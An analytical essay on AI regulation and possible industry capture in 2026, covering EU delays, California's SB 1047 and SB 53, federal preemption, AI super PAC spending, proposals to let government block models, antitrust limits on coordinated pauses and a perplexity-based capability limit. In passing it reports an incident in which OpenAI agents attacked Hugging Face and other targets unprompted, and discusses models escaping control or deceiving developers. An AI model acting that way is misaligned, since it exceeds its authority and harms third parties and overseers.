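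In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for most high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The companies thus got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones.

The public-interest case for the delay is that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. If a law brings $100 million a year in benefits, and the lack of standards raises its yearly cost from $60 million to $110 million, applying it on time would do $10 million a year more harm than good. The Commission first proposed to start the rules sooner if the standards were ready, but the negotiators preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they give companies the full delay even if the standards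 are ready early.

Companies also help to write those standards. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues in early 2024 suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing down the standards bodies, but this was only a suspicion. If minutes or emails confirmed it, the slow progress on standards would be some of the best evidence of capture, rather than the best justification for the delay.

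### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and the bill then needed only the governor's signature to become law. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and could have been liable if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

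Company influence on California's SB 1047 is easiest to see in the amendments made before the veto. In July 2024, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. The next month, legislators made two changes that Anthropic wanted, dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The timing of Anthropic's request and the match between the request and the changes are good evidence that the company helped to weaken the bill, although David Sacks accuses it of wanting rules that are too strict.

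Anthropic's public reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should punish bad results and leave the methods to developers. This approach makes sense for small accidents, which a company can pay for and learn from. It works less well for a catastrophe, because the penalty comes after people have died and the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress. When Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

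A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest developers. If he had mainly been worried about dangerous small models, SB 53 should have troubled him at least as much. His objection to strict standards, which the companies had also raised, explains both decisions better.

A governor could hold that view without any pressure from companies. No state had tried such a law, much of the industry is based in California, and the threat of liability might have discouraged developers from releasing open-weight models that researchers and start-ups use. Newsom also asked independent experts to recommend an alternative, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted no law. There is ample documentation of the companies' opposition but little of its effect on his decision. Records of his staff's advice and of the lobbying of his office that September would reveal more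 about that effect than the veto message does.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws are the main binding rules on frontier developers in the United States, so a federal law that displaced them without replacing them would weaken regulation more than any single amendment. In 2025, Congress considered a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That margin is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry had captured the Senate. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to displace state laws, as the Center for American Progress describes in *Moratoriums and Federal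 Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, but this attempt also failed.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes his earlier demand that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three federal actions that followed. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory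 scheme. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

Such pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent automated decisions from discriminating against people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, and xAI's suit is the kind of industry action that Carpenter and Moss require to show capture. But Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and its costs would have fallen on many ordinary businesses that use AI, so Colorado might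 have softened the law anyway.

The public-interest case for a single federal standard is partly that it would lower compliance costs. If each state law required $200,000 of legal work a year, a developer with $600 million in revenue would spend 0.1% of it complying with three laws and 1.7% complying with fifty different ones. Replacing the three frontier laws would save little now because they are so similar, but it could save much more if the states' laws diverged. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports the related argument that developers need clear rules.

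Bullock makes a different case for federal action, based on expertise. The Great American AI Act would give the federal testing centre $100 million a year and let it set minimum standards for audits. Illinois has few resources to set such standards itself. Bullock considers the Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as drafted, because it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

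Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule about chatbots already on sale if a company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material and might override several states' child safety rules for chatbots.

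He worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. The length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years at the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, and the states could not respond during that time. Congress could still act, but it has found AI laws much harder to pass than the states have.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than federal law, while a floor stops them only from setting weaker ones. The draft is stricter than the states on some points and weaker on others, so the effect of a ceiling varies by subject.

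| Subject | State rule | Federal draft | Result with a ceiling | Result with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours in New York | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours in New York |
| Independent audit | Yearly in Illinois, none in California | Every six months | Every six months | Every six months |
| Model deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Developer must report it | No duty to report it | No duty to report it | Developer must report it to the state |

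A federal floor protects the public better in this comparison, but it gives up some of the uniformity that justified federal action. A single national law that copied the strictest state rule on each subject would end the patchwork of state laws as completely as a lenient one. A company's position on such a law would therefore help to show whether it wants uniformity or lower costs. If it supports only the lenient version, it wants lower costs, even if it argues for uniformity.

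The clause has become narrower since June. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, grew out of the larger draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, the act would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for a floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. If companies seeking weak rules had controlled these drafts, we would expect the clause to become broader. But the bill is not yet law, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective, a decision companies could lobby over with far less public attention.

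### Campaign spending in the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws by funding super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

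The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its other largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit. Industry money therefore supported both sides. If donations to one side count as an attempt to influence regulation, so do donations to the other, and the question in each case is whether the public would gain.

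The most expensive fight was the June primary in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost. However, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore doesn't show that money decided the race or that voters wanted weaker rules.

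Both networks also had high success rates. CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed, with two still to face voters, while Bores was the only loser among those Public First had supported. These figures mean little if the candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this problem using the record of the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC, which backed 74 favourites, all of whom won, and 18 candidates in competitive races, of whom only 10 won.

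Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs, facing hostility from both parties, changed tactics before the general election. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), his analysis of campaign records found that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

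Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Their losses are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because Democrats did well across the country and Public First's Republicans lost too. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which is more direct evidence, but people can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without wanting safety audits. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

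The results fit Peltzman's view that an industry does worse when its opponents are organised and voters are attentive. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. A politician who openly sides with the industry now risks losing votes, which makes it harder to secure a weak law with campaign money.

But election results can't measure influence over legislators who were never in danger of losing. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, perhaps to win the goodwill of people who would be in Congress anyway. It also finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. White argues that the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress has depended largely on fear of their spending, and election results wouldn't show whether a member had quietly dropped an AI bill out of that fear. The new Congress's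 votes on preemption will be better evidence. Researchers could compare members who received money from either network with members of the same party from similar districts who received none, and check what each had said about state AI laws before the money arrived.

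## Applying the tests together to the 2026 proposals

California's SB 53 lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes its reasoning and follows its own framework. In 2026, the leading companies proposed going further by giving the government power to stop a dangerous model and legally permitting rival developers to slow down together. Both proposals have bad precedents. The first resembles the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to decide which airlines could enter the market, and the second resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less. But a legislator who cared only about preventing harm might also want both, after seeing AI models break into the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute could build.

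### Proposals to review or block a model

The mildest approach is voluntary. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that calls for developers to give the government access to models before release, but Quartz notes that it does not make review mandatory. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

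On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

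Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which says the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Under one option, an agency could seek fines, forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could do so if the developer skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To guard against abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

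On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the 37-page text was last edited on 29 September, has an empty findings section, and never mentions Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the draft translated the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

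The draft would make the Department of Commerce the regulator and require outside evaluations every 180 days. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that Commerce would have to petition a federal court. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

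The table compares these proposals with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act. CFO Dive describes the bill's blocking power.

| Proposal | Evaluation | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | By CAISI before release, with a deadline | Not CAISI | None for CAISI |
| Anthropic framework | By an independent evaluator, regularly | An agency, directly or through a court | Missing or poor evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe |
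| Anthropic draft bill | By an independent evaluator, every 180 days | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act | By an independent evaluator | Commerce | Its own written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |

### Why critics call the same proposals too strict and too weak

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the framework would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, saying in its full title that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Yet in October, Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy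 group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Those who see a barrier can point to the cost of mandatory evaluation. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. The blueprint says it would avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but it doesn't define the threshold or specify who pays. It also calls for institutions that update their own standards, and Khan warns that the most technically capable company would always be well placed to influence the updates.

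A clause in Anthropic's framework that has attracted less attention would have large developers monitor for unauthorised distillation of their models and report it to the agency and to each other. The clause has a safety purpose, because distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. But distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for a challenger to catch up, so the clause would protect incumbents even if the copied abilities were harmless.

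Those who think the proposals are too weak rely mainly on the draft bill. Hashim points out that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and require licences. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin notes that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks it could therefore be harder to get a court order against a model than it is now.

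These criticisms are compatible because they mostly concern different clauses. A law could be cheap for five large companies to comply with, expensive for a sixth company, and too weak to prevent an accident.

### Who would pay

The cost test counts against the claim that Anthropic's proposals are an entry barrier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Anthropic would therefore impose most of the costs on itself and its largest rivals. The draft bill keeps a $500 million revenue test, which exempts most entrants, but a start-up with a very large research budget could still be covered.

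A power to block a model creates another cost, the sales lost during the block. A 45-day block lasts about 12% of a year, so a challenger that sells only one model would lose about 12% of its annual revenue, while an incumbent that earns equal amounts from five models would lose about 2.5% if one were blocked. The expected cost is small if blocks are rare, since a 1% chance of a block each year would reduce the challenger's annual revenue by an average of 0.12%.

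It also matters whether a developer needs permission to release a model. Under Anthropic's draft, a company may release a model unless a court stops it. Under a licence, the company must wait for approval, and Carpenter's model of product approval predicts that even an honest regulator will approve familiar companies sooner. OpenAI's pre-release evaluation could favour familiar companies in the same way. Its deadline lowers that barrier by limiting how long a newcomer would wait, but also makes the evaluation a weaker safeguard.

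The result of this test is unknown for OpenAI's blueprint. Entrants would have little to fear if the threshold resembled California's and the government paid for the evaluations. If the threshold were low and every developer had to pay fees, Khan's tollbooth would be a fair description.

### Whether the proposals follow measured risk

Anthropic's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the states' threshold, so it would cover more of the capable models that California's law misses. The framework also suggests adding a capability threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Both features are consistent with a sincere attempt to regulate according to risk, although the revenue and spending tests would still exempt some developers of dangerous models.

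The word "imminent" in the draft bill is harder to justify. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discussed the incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being told to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that wanted to stop the model after the first incident might have struggled to prove that a billion-dollar loss was imminent. Anthropic last edited its draft about two weeks after the essay appeared.

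Suppose a 45-day block would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion, and an accident would cost $100 billion. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than two percentage points, whether the accident would happen next week or next year. A test of imminence makes sense if the government can act later at no extra risk, but less so if thieves could copy the model in the meantime.

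Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compares the draft with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objects that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He adds that American workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the company, so he thinks Commerce should also be able to act before arguing its case.

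Cimino also said that the draft had taken its thresholds from California law and it was probably time to re-evaluate them. The figures are easier to defend here than in California, where they determine what a company has to write about. Blocking a model burdens a company much more than requiring a report, so a legislator might reasonably require a greater danger before allowing it.

Nobody can yet say whether OpenAI's blueprint follows risk. Khan observes that it never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on the term. There is also no accepted way to measure two of its main subjects, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI). Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop methods with the companies.

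### Staff movement and dependence

The result of the staff test is unknown for every proposal, because no agency has used any of these powers and there are no decisions to compare with officials' later jobs. A similar problem could arise under the draft bill, which lets a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants another contract has much the same reason to be lenient as an official who hopes for a job with the developer.

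Anthropic had suggested better protection in June, in a framework that mentions cooling-off periods for evaluators, a common fund to pay them and random assignment in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act would instead have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the evaluators remain independent of the companies, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, an essay on LessWrong.

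Khan thinks the government could do the evaluations itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. That would remove the evaluators' dependence on contracts but leave the revolving door between the government and the companies.

### Who drafted the proposals

The drafting test produces the most evidence, because Anthropic wrote both its framework and the later bill. The table compares them.

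| Subject | Public framework, June | Private draft, late September |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government develops standards and explores licences | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Updating the rules | Agency rules could keep guidance current | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| Grounds for a block | Include a significant risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe |
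| State laws | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

All four changes would make Anthropic's obligations lighter or more predictable. The draft is stronger elsewhere, and Hashim prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

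Anthropic had a reason other than avoiding safety rules to fear a powerful regulator. The government had put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This could explain why the draft makes Commerce go to court and limits its discretion, but not why it would stop state courts from suspending a model. Cimino also said that the draft would leave in place export controls, which the government had used against the company in June. The draft would therefore give Anthropic little protection against similar action.

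Suppose that 60% of companies seeking weak oversight would drop standards for evaluators between a public proposal and a private draft, and that 20% of other companies would do so for other reasons. Dropping the standards would then raise the estimated probability that a company wants weak oversight from 20% to 43%. Congress has not adopted the draft and policy has not shifted, so this does not prove capture. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not support a law unless it limited regulation. A company that expects this might ask for less to get something passed.

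Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, and Cimino said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by the company's chief executive on 30 November, outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Whether the next legislative text restores the June standards will be better evidence of the company's aims than either essay.

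Other companies have also had chances to influence drafts. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models, a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan bill, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on text that the public had not seen. Their requests remain unknown. The FRONTIER Act and any other pending bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027. The new Congress would then have to start again, which would give researchers more drafts to compare.

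### The case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, opposes a central AI regulator on public-choice grounds. Public choice is the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. An agency that can stop a model controls something worth billions of dollars, which gives many groups a reason to lobby it. Incumbents may fear a cheaper rival, a profession may fear that the model will replace its members, and politicians may dislike the model's output. Officials also take the blame for an accident but not for a useful model that never appears. Congress could create the agency to prevent catastrophes but couldn't ensure that later officials used it only for that.

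The Civil Aeronautics Board and the government's treatment of Anthropic both support this argument. But the government acted without an AI regulator, and Mowshowitz argues that a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court would be better than the improvised use of export controls. Anthropic's framework suggests holding models of equal capability to the same standard and giving developers a fast appeal. These rules would make favouritism harder to hide, though they wouldn't prevent all of it.

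In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes instead that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Hashim quotes Bullock's warning that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the least bothersome audits, and Ball's certifiers would face similar pressure because they need customers. The government could withdraw authorisation from lenient certifiers, but the office that did so would be a central regulator that companies could lobby.

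Ball's objection is strongest against a licence that officials can refuse for vague reasons. It is much weaker against publicly funded tests, because a biased test does less damage when nobody needs permission to release a model and outsiders can repeat the test.

### What antitrust law forbids

The second kind of proposal needs no regulator at first, because the companies would restrain themselves, but American law may prevent them from doing so jointly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the justification. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and a joint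 pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies carries the highest risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

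For a pause to work, companies would need firm commitments, notice of each other's results, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. These features would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Courts might also reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

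*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust cases may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests a legal safe harbour modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

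In July 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff proposed to exempt some safety cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. How much such an exemption could harm competition depends on which agreements it protects. Companies could share test results or warn each other about attacks and still be free to compete, but permission to agree on when to train or release models would let them limit output.

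Felstead's preferred solution avoids an exemption. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. Congress would also have to defend the rule in public.

### Why critics see a cartel

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would allow embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

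A critic would say those last words describe a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

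Companies could profit from a slowdown even if it prevented no accidents. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year training new models. If they all stop for six months, each could save up to $5 billion while its existing customers keep paying. None would stop alone, because its customers would move to whichever rival released a better model first. The public would lose six months of improvements, but the chance of catastrophe might fall. The companies would save less if they had already committed to paying for the computing power.

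The effect on challengers depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a challenger's scores 70, and each improves by ten points a month. If both stop for three months, the gap stays at 30. If only the leader slows, to two points a month, the scores after three months are 106 and 100, and the gap shrinks to six. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic's preferred version would restrain only the very best models, not those of companies that were catching up. A version that froze everyone in place would fit the accusation of a cartel much better than this one, which would help its members' competitors.

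The following terms would help to separate safety coordination from an agreement to limit output.

| Question | Safety coordination | Restriction of output |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a slowdown? | A published test of a dangerous capability | The companies' own decision |
| Who decides when it ends? | A government body or an independent auditor | The companies |
| Who must slow down? | Developers of models that reach the danger level | Everyone, including challengers well behind |
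| What may rivals share? | Test results and security warnings | Prices, customers and commercial release plans |
| How long does the permission last? | Until a fixed date, unless Congress renews it | Indefinitely |

A company fails the barrier-removal test if it would support a slowdown only if challengers had to join. Amodei's August statement suggests that Anthropic would pass, but the company has not yet had to choose between two actual bills. In the November essay, he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks without requiring rivals to do the same, which is better evidence of sincerity than a proposal to slow down together.

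The four tests give the following results for coordination.

| Test | Evidence so far | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Customers wait for better models, while developers may save on training | Whether challengers would be free to catch up |
| Measured risk | Rogue hacking incidents and rapid gains in cyber tests support some precaution | Which result would start or end a slowdown |
| Staff movement | Nobody has made any decisions yet | Who would run the tests, and where they used to work |
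| Drafting | The leading developers endorsed a possible pause, and Amodei asked for government support | Which clauses of an exemption the companies requested |

### The dispute over perplexity

Any agreement to limit capability needs a way to measure it, and the companies have begun to propose their own. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web (November 2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

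perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first word, *p*₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* words. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity unless they showed their safeguards.

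On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

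For example, suppose model A has a perplexity of 6.0 and has had little reinforcement learning, while model B has a perplexity of 6.5 but has had much more and is better at hacking. A limit that blocked models with a perplexity below 6.2 would stop A and allow B, although B is more dangerous. The limit would favor companies that are strong in reinforcement learning over those that are better at the earlier stage of training.

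Both companies would therefore have a stake in the choice even if both were sincere. Kaplan's objections are sound, but they could also help Anthropic if a perplexity limit would restrict it sooner than OpenAI, which is unknown. If every developer tested its models on the same text and published the results, outsiders could work out which company would reach each limit first. A government evaluator could also check whether models just above the limit were less dangerous than those just below it, using tests that the companies had not chosen.
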